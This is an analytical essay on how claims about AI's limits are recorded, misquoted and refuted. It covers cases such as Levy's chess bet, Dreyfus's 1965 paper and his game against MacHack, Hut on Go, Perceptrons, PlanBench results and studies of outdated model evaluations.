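The claim about rook endings shows how someone who sets out to refute a claim has a reason to remember it. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints Levy's account of 1974, in which he bet the CHAOS team $100 that they could not program such an ending within a year. They paid him at the next tournament and admitted that they had been unable even to start. On the same page, the programmer Ken Thompson, who was at the 1974 tournament, recalls Levy saying that a computer would "never" play this ending. Thompson worked out that night that a computer could simply store the right answer for every position, and he then spent about ten years on such tables. Levy may have said both things. The "never" survives because it annoyed Thompson, who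 set out to refute it and told the story three decades later.

Arlazarov's bet was riskier than Levy may have known. In August 1977, the year of the bet, programmers from Arlazarov's group published a paper in Russian on the rook ending.

No published count compares how often people retell Levy's bet with how often they retell refuted claims about chess, and making one would be difficult. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tried to count how often people repeat film lines by using search engines. Searching for a line alone also found people who were not quoting the film, and adding the film's title excluded many who were. In the end they used the counts only to filter lines that users had already listed. Retellings of Levy's bet would be even harder to count, because the parties never wrote it down and every writer words it differently. His remark about science fiction has a fixed, searchable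 wording, so a simple count would favour the refuted claim even if people told both stories equally often. Someone would also have to decide which statements are limit claims. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's line that no program could play "even amateur chess", for instance, described the programs of 1965, so it may not count as one.

### Lists of missed deadlines and lists of refuted impossibilities

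The paper in which that line appears is itself an early collection of failed forecasts, but the failures are those of optimists. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a talk that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave in 1957. Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
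- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them

Dreyfus hoped people in the field would meet on the tenth anniversary to compare the forecasts with what had happened. In the meantime, he reported that the chess program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He also found that Pappus had known, around AD 300, the proof about triangles that a computer had produced and one reviewer had praised as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years.

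In the same talk, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This forecast is bolder than the one about chess, but it has no date, so nobody could list it as a missed deadline in 1967 or any other year. Dreyfus recognized how much the date matters. He cites Herbert Gelernter, who wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus calls this the first prediction short-range enough to have been discredited already.

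Dreyfus's own main claim had no deadline. He argued that two of the four kinds of intelligent activity he distinguished would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the only known example was the human brain. Someone compiling missed deadlines in 1970 could have included Simon and Gelernter but not Dreyfus, whether he was right or wrong.

The same history can supply both a list of missed deadlines and a list of refuted claims of impossibility. In the case of chess, Simon's forecast belongs on the first list and Levy's 1973 forecast on the second. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If this is also true of AI, compilers will always find material for either list, and their rule for choosing entries will determine the lesson before anyone examines the forecasts.

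A recent collection includes predictions that expected too much of AI and predictions that expected too little, but its results still depend on how the predictions were chosen. Every year Jessica Taylor scores old predictions about AI and gathers new ones. In *2025 in AI predictions* she calls the collection a convenience sample, meaning that she takes what she comes across. She also says she prefers specific predictions about the near future because she can score them sooner. Of twelve predictions about 2025 that she scored, nine had expected too much of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and an anonymous account had expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. A prediction that researchers would mostly abandon a standard training method was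 partly correct.

The other two were limit claims. Marcus had said that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025, and Taylor scored this as correct. In 2023 she had doubted that models would solve a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025. She marked that as false and wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models, especially those that reason at length before they answer.

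Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon. The nine failures she cites are therefore good evidence about people who make bold short-term forecasts, but poor evidence about forecasters in general. Her preference for near dates also excludes most claims that AI will never do something.

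## The view that the record understates failure: claims that lapse unnoticed

Levy's wager and Ken Thompson's annoyance each gave someone a reason to check whether a claim about chess had held. Most claims about the limits of present-day AI appear in research papers, and usually nobody has such a reason to check them. A team tests a model, reports that it fails at some task and moves on. When a later model does the task, nobody issues a correction, and other researchers go on citing the paper as a description of what AI can do. One survey of research on the limitations of language models covers 14,648 papers, so a great many claims could fail this way without becoming anecdotes.

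On this view, the famous refutations are a small part of the total. That alone would not make the true refutation rate higher than the remembered record suggests, because nearly every entry on a list of failed predictions has failed, and the forgotten claims would have to fail even more often to raise the rate. The view is easier to defend for claims that people still quote as open. If AI systems have already refuted some of these, counting them as open makes the estimated rate too low.

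### How a result goes out of date

A published result ages in stages. A company releases a model, and researchers choose it, test it and write up what they find. They may post a preprint, which is a version that has not been through peer review. A journal receives the manuscript and eventually publishes it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured how old the newest model in a paper was at each stage, using 1,845 evaluations of language models published between 2023 and November 2026:

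| Stage | Median age of the newest model tested |
|---|---|
| Authors post a preprint | 218 days |
| Journal receives a manuscript | 299 days |
| Journal article appears online | about 505 days |

The rows cover different sets of papers, so they do not trace the history of a typical paper. For example, only a third of the journal articles had a known date of receipt. Among those with usable dates, the median wait from receipt to publication was 137 days.

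Companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Among the 2026 papers whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor did. Faster peer review would not help much, because for 81% of the journal articles published after a successor, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. Gabashvili points out that a successor isn't necessarily better at the task a paper studied, so these figures don't show that the papers' conclusions no longer hold.

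The lag is also large in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in a paper grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous kind of study, tested models with a median age of 21 months. The choice of model seems to explain this better than the time that trials take, since 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials fell into that group. Half of the trials that named a model family did not say which version they used, so readers cannot tell exactly what succeeded or failed.

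Citation is the last stage, and it can go on for decades. Authors who cite a failure don't have to say which model failed.

### Bowman on underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) was the first full statement of the problem. Bowman, a natural language processing researcher, defines underclaiming as making scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. He thinks researchers do it partly in reaction to hype.

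Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who showed that a simple program could alter reading-comprehension problems so that leading systems got them wrong while people did not. The best system's score fell from 81 out of 100 on the ordinary problems to 39 on one altered set. In 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same set. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", which by then worked quite differently. Bowman is right that the citation was misleading, though XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the altered problems than on the ordinary ones.

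Bowman also measured the lag in a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all of which analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT had scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have analysed with much the same code, scored 96%.

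Some citations turn a narrow claim into a broader one. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Their claim is about the limits of a method, and Bowman accepts it if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. On that definition, a program could translate perfectly without access to meaning. Other authors cited the argument as though it were a finding about how badly particular models perform. Two of them used it to motivate a technical adjustment to training, although the adjusted model would still learn from form alone.

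Other citations leave out how the test was made. Some test writers keep only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model is bound to score close to zero, however good it is in general, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman found papers citing such scores as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He does not ask the same of successes, because researchers deliberately repeat successes with each new generation of models but rarely retest failures. This difference in retesting is probably the best argument for the view that failed claims lapse unnoticed. Bowman's evidence for it is limited, however, because apart from the conference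 sample, it consists of misleading citations he went looking for, much as compilers of failed predictions go looking for their examples.

### Later measurements

The largest later study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

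The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Few papers state when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class after testing only particular models. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. This is the habit Bowman described, but the 52.5% includes both favourable and unfavourable conclusions, so it isn't the share of papers that make claims about AI's limits.

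If outdated models were the main reason for negative results, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor expected this but did not find it. Many reported failures could still have lapsed, because newer models may easily do tasks that an old model failed. Reported successes are less affected, since newer models can usually do those tasks too. But Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they did not rerun any tests.

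Researchers seldom rerun them. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found only three that had clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the 40 by hand for variety, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. His distinction between two ways of reporting the same result is more useful. The claim "Large language models achieve 68%" can become false with the next release, whereas "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true if it was true once.

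### PlanBench: from GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

PlanBench is one test with a long enough history to follow. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of it in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, the model reads a description of coloured blocks on a table and lists the moves that would stack them in a given order. A program then checks the plan. The researchers tested GPT-3, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and an open model called BLOOM, and concluded that simple planning tasks were "far beyond the current capabilities of LLMs".

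Their title omits the word "current". One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, was more specific on Twitter, writing that off-the-shelf GPT-3 was "pretty bad" at these problems. The Next Web covered the work and stated in its headline that large language models can't plan. A follow-up study, *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, confirmed the failure on Blocksworld but tested 18 kinds of planning problem and had a few clear successes, so the general claim was already doubtful for models of that period.

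Valmeekam and his colleagues kept testing new models. The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved. Where they tried prompts both with and without a worked example, it gives the better result. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but disguises the names of objects and actions.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-GPT3 | 41 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
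| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The last row comes from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), written within about a week of the release of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much worse on larger problems, solving 24% of a set with 6 to 20 blocks, and it recognised impossible goals only 27% of the time.

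Later models have done better still. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash without outside help averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 scored much lower unless the researchers combined it with their own planning method.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, where the usual PlanBench set has at most five. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the latest models overturn the earlier finding that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks. They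 add that conventional programs keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

Whether a claim about AI's limits has been refuted depends on which claim is meant. The scores of GPT-3 and BLOOM still stand, and so does the statement about what language models could do in 2022. The 2024 paper contains a broader claim about a method. In it, the researchers say that they and many others had argued that "standard" language models, which produce text one piece at a time, work by a kind of approximate retrieval and are unlikely to acquire the reasoning that planning requires. They classify o1 as a different kind of system, a large reasoning model, so under their classification its success doesn't count against the claim. It does count against the claim if all these systems are large language models, as Corrêa and colleagues call them.

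Although the distinction looks convenient because it let the claim survive the first model that did well, OpenAI had drawn it too, announcing that it was "resetting the counter back to 1" to mark a new series. A strict scorer might also call the claim unscorable because it uses the word "unlikely". The PlanBench claim is a poor example of one that lapsed unnoticed, because the critics themselves published the scores that put it in doubt.

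### "The Illusion of Thinking" and a reply

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a widely discussed paper about reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared models that reason at length with otherwise similar models that do not, on puzzles they could make gradually harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. They concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations".

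A reply appeared the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which one of the two authors thanks the AI model Claude Opus for most of the writing. They object that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer, and that the automatic scoring could not tell when a puzzle had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with disks, shows why length matters. Moving N disks from one peg to another takes at least

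2^N − 1 moves,

which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A short computer program can generate all the moves, but a model that must list each one may run out of room first. The objection gives another possible cause for some of the zeros. It doesn't establish that the models would have solved the puzzles with more room.

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on planning problems that included stacking blocks, which was also one of the Apple puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 block-stacking (Blocksworld) problems, and the best models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts. These results are strong evidence that reasoning models can keep a long sequence of moves correct, although the problems were not the Apple puzzles themselves. Room to reason was still a constraint, because Gemini sometimes reached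 its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of words) on disguised problems.

Shojaee and colleagues measured a collapse in particular models, and later results do not change that measurement. They also wrote of fundamental limitations in reasoning models as a class, but they named no puzzle size that such models would never solve. If a newer model solves puzzles with twice as many blocks, a defender can reply that it will collapse at four times as many. That is very likely true, since any finite system, including a person with a pencil, fails at some size. Without a stated size, the claim is almost impossible to score as right or wrong.

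### PlanningBench: a narrower claim from 2026

*PlanningBench* (2026), a more recent paper, states its result more carefully. It tests models on writing plans that must satisfy a checklist of requirements. The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, met 92% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63% of cases. The paper describes the test as challenging "even for the strongest evaluated models" and reports substantial remaining limitations in structured planning.

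The claim concerns the models tested in 2026, so a later model that met every requirement in every case would not refute it. But if someone cited the result as proof that AI cannot produce reliable plans, the later model would be strong evidence against that broader claim.

### Measured failures are not limit claims

Critics of the understatement view can therefore reply that most of these papers, like Marcus's test of GPT-2, reported a failure without claiming that AI could never succeed, though some had incautious titles. Even "language models can't plan" most naturally refers to the models of the day. Some research does bear on future models, such as the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, but a low score alone doesn't predict how later models will perform.

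The rate of failed claims can depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose 100 papers report that models failed a test, and later models pass the tests in 80 of them. Only ten of the papers claimed that no model of that kind would ever do the task, and later models have refuted four of those claims. The rate is 80% if every overtaken result counts as a refuted limit claim, but 40% if only the actual limit claims count. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

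The reply only partly answers the view, because an author who cites a measured failure as proof of a general limit makes a new claim, which can be wrong even if the original paper's claims were careful. Linzen's sentence about current deep learning systems, for example, was his own claim, not Jia and Liang's. Many of the claims that lapse unnoticed may be made this way, in passing, in the introductions of papers about something else. They would be hard to collect, and a search limited to papers that test models would miss many of them.

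## What the critics actually wrote, and how memory changes it

Someone who cites one model's failure as a limit on all AI is making a new claim. People who retell a critic's words often make one too, by leaving out a date or a hedge, or by turning a remark about existing machines into a prediction about future ones. The new claim may then be refuted even though the original was not. Anyone who wants to know whether a famous claim was refuted has to read what the critic wrote.

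### Dreyfus's paper of 1965

In a list of signs that AI research was stagnating, Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper says "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" and adds that the world championship is only two years away, a dig at Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer champion by 1967. The word "still" and the mention of the deadline show that Dreyfus is describing the programs of 1965. The ten-year-old's win over Simon's program, in 35 moves in October 1960, had also already happened.

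The line may have been too harsh even as a description. Billwall's *MacHack Attack* reports that by 1962 a student named Alan Kotok had finished a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could beat beginners. Whether that is "amateur chess" depends on how weak a player can be and still count as an amateur.

Dreyfus makes his predictions near the end of the paper, where he divides intelligent activity into four areas:

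| Area | Some of his examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, checkers | Good |
| Complex formal | chess, Go | Open to computers "to only a small extent" |

Chess, like checkers, has exact rules, but no computer can work through every line of play. Dreyfus thought that something at the edge of human players' attention draws them to a promising part of the board before they start counting out moves, whereas a digital computer could only count. But he allowed that a person with a machine to do the counting would be "a formidable opponent".

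Dreyfus concluded that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. The computing researcher Paul Armer had argued that even if machines have an upper limit, nothing shows that present machines are close to it. Dreyfus replied that the current difficulties suggest "that the boundary is near".

### The game against Greenblatt's program

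Richard Greenblatt began writing a chess program at MIT, where Dreyfus taught, in November 1966. According to Rheingold (1985), his thesis adviser, Marvin Minsky, had tried to discourage him, saying there was little hope of progress in chess software. If this is true, Minsky, one of the founders of AI, shared some of Dreyfus's pessimism about chess, though Minsky's remark is far less well known.

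The program, MacHack, searched only moves that seemed plausible. A search five moves deep covered 127,575 possibilities, while a full search with 30 legal moves in each position would cover 30^5, about 24 million. In January 1967 MacHack entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, where it drew one game, lost four and earned a provisional rating of 1239. According to billwall, its rating was 1529 by the end of 1968, when the average in the US Chess Federation was around 1500.

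Dreyfus played MacHack in 1967 and lost. Accounts differ on how the game came about. Seymour Papert, an MIT researcher, wrote that he had arranged it. Rheingold writes that Papert manoeuvred Dreyfus into a public match. In an account quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, a colleague named Sussman simply brought Dreyfus over for a friendly game. Simon, who watched, called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers".

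Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, but a chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* considers him a beginner. The game is therefore weak evidence of the program's strength, and the tournament ratings are much better evidence that a computer could play amateur chess by 1968.

SIGART, the newsletter of a group of AI researchers, printed the moves together with the words "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him, because he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about that sentence. As Papert reproduces it, the newsletter's version lacks the word "still", which would have shown readers that the sentence was about a particular time.

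### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) gives the fullest answer to this defence in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". The memo is hostile, but in a note Papert points out that "no program can" may mean either that no existing program can or that none possibly could, and he leaves open who misread whom.

Papert then asks whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong chess program was about to appear. Dreyfus used it to support a conclusion about the future. Papert also asks whether Dreyfus, if he could defend the sentence by saying "it was true when I wrote it", would say the same about his claim that digital computers cannot behave intelligently once a computer did so.

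Papert's main argument is a dilemma about whether Greenblatt's chess program was a significant development. If Dreyfus says no, because the program is not world champion and does not think as people do, then the boundary he called near lies beyond what most human players can manage, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were not deluding themselves. If he says yes, then he was wrong about chess, and others have reason to distrust the method he used to place the boundary everywhere else.

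Dreyfus could have taken the first option without contradicting himself, since an average tournament player is a long way from the world champion and "a small extent" could include some chess. But Papert is right that "near" would then mean very little.

He also attacks the division between checkers and chess. He accepts 7 and 30 as plausible averages for the number of legal moves in a position, so a program that looks n moves ahead faces

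7^n sequences in checkers and 30^n in chess.

Looking seven moves ahead in checkers gives 823,543 sequences, and looking four moves ahead in chess gives 810,000. A computer that can do either search can do the other, and a faster computer can look further ahead in both games. Papert complains that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. In 1950, Turing had made much the same point about storage.

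### Which of his claims failed

Greenblatt's program did not refute the sentence about amateur chess, because that sentence described the situation in 1965 and the program came later. The prediction that significant progress on chess would have to wait for a different sort of computer did fail, because Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was a digital computer and its victory was clearly significant. Whether MacHack had already refuted the prediction thirty years earlier is harder to say, since Dreyfus never explained what would count as significant. "To only a small extent" and "the boundary is near" also turned out wrong, but they are too vague for anyone to say when.

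His prediction about the non-formal area has done no better. Digital computers now translate ordinary language and recognise distorted patterns, though Dreyfus wrote in a footnote that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers". The footnote counts against him even if, as a defender might say, the neural networks they use resemble the alternative he had in mind. Nobody programs these networks rule by rule, and he had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose parts would not carry out "simple, easily described functions".

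He therefore belongs on a list of refuted limit claims, but for different sentences from the one people quote. A compiler who uses the amateur-chess line will record a claim that failed within two years, whereas the prediction in the paper took up to 32 years to fail beyond dispute. The two entries would lead to very different estimates of how quickly limit claims fail.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge Dreyfus's paper more favourably in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They call much of it astoundingly prescient, because Dreyfus foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade and saw how much trouble ambiguous language would cause. They think he went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes. They also credit him with predicting that decent chess computers were "still a long way off", which seems generous, given that MacHack reached an average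 tournament rating three years after the paper.

They also misquote him as claiming that "the boundary may be near", when he wrote "is", not "may be". The misquotation makes him sound more cautious than he was. A strict scorer would also judge the misquoted claim less harshly, because it is compatible with almost anything.

### How a child's win became a prediction

Many accounts instead have Dreyfus saying that no computer could beat a ten-year-old. The 1965 paper makes no such claim, and we can trace how the story changed.

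In June 1966 The New Yorker ran a humorous item about the paper, which Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* excerpts. According to the magazine, the paper "says computers can't, and won't". The item also told the story of the ten-year-old correctly, as the defeat of one program in its latest recorded game. Nineteen years later, Rheingold wrote that Dreyfus doubted that a chess program "of any significance could ever be built". This is close to the paper's prediction, but it leaves out the restriction to digital computers.

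The version of the prediction that mentions a child appears in billwall's 2008 article, where Dreyfus is said to have claimed that no chess program could beat "even a 10-year-old child". At least one other website has the identical sentence, so somebody probably copied it. The wording looks like a blend of two passages, the general remark that no program can play "even amateur chess" and the anecdote about the novice. Each passage is about the past or present, but the combined version reads like a claim about a permanent limit on chess programs.

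Papert might have said that Dreyfus encouraged this. He complained that Dreyfus's paper gives the impression that novices can typically beat chess programs, and a reader with that impression might easily misremember it as a statement. Some readers remembered only the general idea. One commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* recalls from a book read long ago that Dreyfus considered chess "fundamentally too difficult for a computer".

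Time alone doesn't explain the changes. The chess coach who annotated the game wrote half a century after it was played, yet he keeps the 1960 defeat separate from the remark about 1965, because he was working from Dreyfus's 1972 book, which he cites by page number. The version with the child probably spread because it makes a better story, in which Dreyfus says a machine can't beat a child and then loses to a machine himself.

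### Taube's football and Searle's room

An exact quotation can also change a claim's meaning. In 2013 a contributor to an online discussion posted a short list of scientists who, he thought, had made up their pessimism about AI. One entry came from a 1960 letter in which Mortimer Taube wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". The contributor remarked that computers had begun to beat amateurs regularly soon afterwards.

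Another participant looked up the letter and posted the surrounding passage. Taube's argument was about what playing a game involves. A person sees at a glance that the line between two pieces is empty, but a digital machine has to calculate it, and Taube did not regard these as the same thing. He thought much of the enjoyment of chess comes from such spatial relationships. He concluded that machines cannot play games in the usual sense of the word, however good their moves are.

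The compiler then marked the entry as apparently wrong. Taube's argument isn't very good, as the participant who defended him pointed out, since people blind from birth play chess. But no victory by a computer could refute it, because he never denied that a machine could choose winning moves. His claim is therefore unscorable by the definitions used here. The entry for Dreyfus stayed on the list. It correctly notes that he mocked chess computers two years before one beat him, but it doesn't identify any prediction that failed.

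Readers can easily make the same mistake about the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer following such instructions would not understand it either. Armstrong and colleagues stress that the argument places no limit on what a machine can do. Searle assumes that the computer answers as well as a person, so a fluent chatbot is not evidence against his argument.

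They nevertheless try to get testable predictions out of arguments like this. They take the intuitions behind Searle's paper to predict that researchers who built AI from symbols with suggestive names, such as "red" and "block", would fail, and they count this prediction as correct. They reduce the philosopher John Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem rules out AI to the much weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced systems. They admit that the philosophers might not accept these versions. The method is useful for comparing arguments with events, but the results don't belong in Searle's or Lucas's record, since neither of them made the predictions.

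### Hofstadter, Go and perceptrons

Douglas Hofstadter often appears in lists as someone who thought computers would never beat the best human chess players. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone, and his answer begins with "No". He then says there may be programs that can beat anyone, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

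Deep Blue could only play chess, so it refuted the original claim as thoroughly as it did the popular version. The popular version omits the reason the claim was interesting, which is that Hofstadter had bet on a connection between chess and general intelligence. That connection turned out not to exist, and he accepted this quickly. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a single game against Garry Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought.

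The best-known remark about Go comes from the same newspaper. In July 1997, two months after Kasparov lost his match, it quoted Piet Hut as saying that "it may be a hundred years" before a computer beats humans at Go, and maybe even longer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than nineteen years later. Retellings tend to say that experts predicted it would take a century, but Hut was an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game, and he said only that it "may" take that long. AlphaGo would have refuted him if he had said "will". A strict scorer has to call his actual remark unscorable, though it is fair to say that he was badly surprised.

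In the same article, Hut said that a reasonably intelligent person could learn within a few months to beat every existing Go program. His claim was about the programs of 1997, as Dreyfus's was about those of 1965, so AlphaGo has no bearing on it.

The third case involves Papert himself. In 1969 he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks. People often say that it proved neural networks unable to compute even "exclusive or", the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof for a single unit is short. Let the unit give 1 when

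w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights and θ is a threshold. With both inputs at 0 the unit must give 0, so θ cannot be negative. With one input at 1 it must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, and the unit wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are 1.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by detecting when both inputs are 1 and cancelling the output. Researchers knew this well before 1969. Minsky and Papert's theorems, which are still true, are about networks with one layer of adjustable weights, including networks much more general than the single unit.

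Minsky and Papert proved no such result about networks with many layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment. Other researchers eventually rejected it. Networks with many layers became practical to train in the 1980s, and today's language models are networks of this kind. Nobody would now defend the word "sterile", but the judgment didn't specify a task or a date, so it is hard to treat as a claim about AI's limits. Making it was an odd lapse for Papert, who only a year earlier had accused Dreyfus of deciding that a problem was unsolvable whenever a particular algorithm failed.

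All five of these famous claims (Dreyfus, Taube, Hofstadter, Hut, and Minsky and Papert) count as refuted in their popular versions. In the original wording, two are refuted and three are unscorable. The refutation rate falls from 100% to 40% if unscorable claims count in the total, but stays at 100% if they don't. Reading the originals turns up no claim that held, which is unsurprising since all five are famous because people thought they had failed.

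### Hindsight bias

Careless copying could explain the changes so far. Psychologists have also found a more general tendency called hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they misremember what they had expected or overestimate how predictable the result was.

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while readers who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. The effect was similar when Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently. For example, those told that it had ended in a stalemate with a peace treaty gave that outcome 27%, compared with 12% among readers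 who didn't know the result.

Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other students who didn't know it would. The estimates were still too high. People apparently could not set aside what they had learned, and did not notice how much it had affected them.

In the same year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied how people remember real forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they had asked students to give probabilities for events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, without warning, they asked the students to recall those numbers as accurately as they could. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The distortion was greater after several months than after two weeks.

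The effect is real but modest. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in a 2004 meta-analysis and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the answers of people who knew an outcome and those of people who didn't. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. With no bias, that figure would be 50%. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, published in 1991, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found a correlation of 0.17, meaning that knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

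Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found a larger hindsight effect when people learned that something had happened than when they learned that it had not. If this carries over to AI, hindsight should distort memories of refuted claims about AI's limits more than memories of claims that held, because a refutation is an event and there is usually no event when a claim holds.

These experiments used numerical probabilities, so they can't show how often people misquote critics, but they do suggest why readers believe misquotations. To someone who grew up with chess programs that beat everyone, it seems obvious that computers would become good at chess, and believable that a philosopher in 1965 denied they could beat a child. Hindsight may also hide how many people agreed with the critics. A Go player who agreed with Hut's hundred-year estimate in 1997 may sincerely remember doubting it. The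 critic then looks like a lone fool, when he may have said what most informed people thought.

### Stretching other people's claims and narrowing one's own

Critics are misquoted, but they can also misrepresent their opponents. Armstrong and colleagues recall two tricks from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments: extending an opponent's claim as far as possible and making one's own as narrow as possible. If Papert is right, Dreyfus used the first. To show how far the mythology of chess machines had gone, Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that the machines could match the textbook moves of a master game into the middle game. He left out the next sentence, in which Wiener says that when the machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities".

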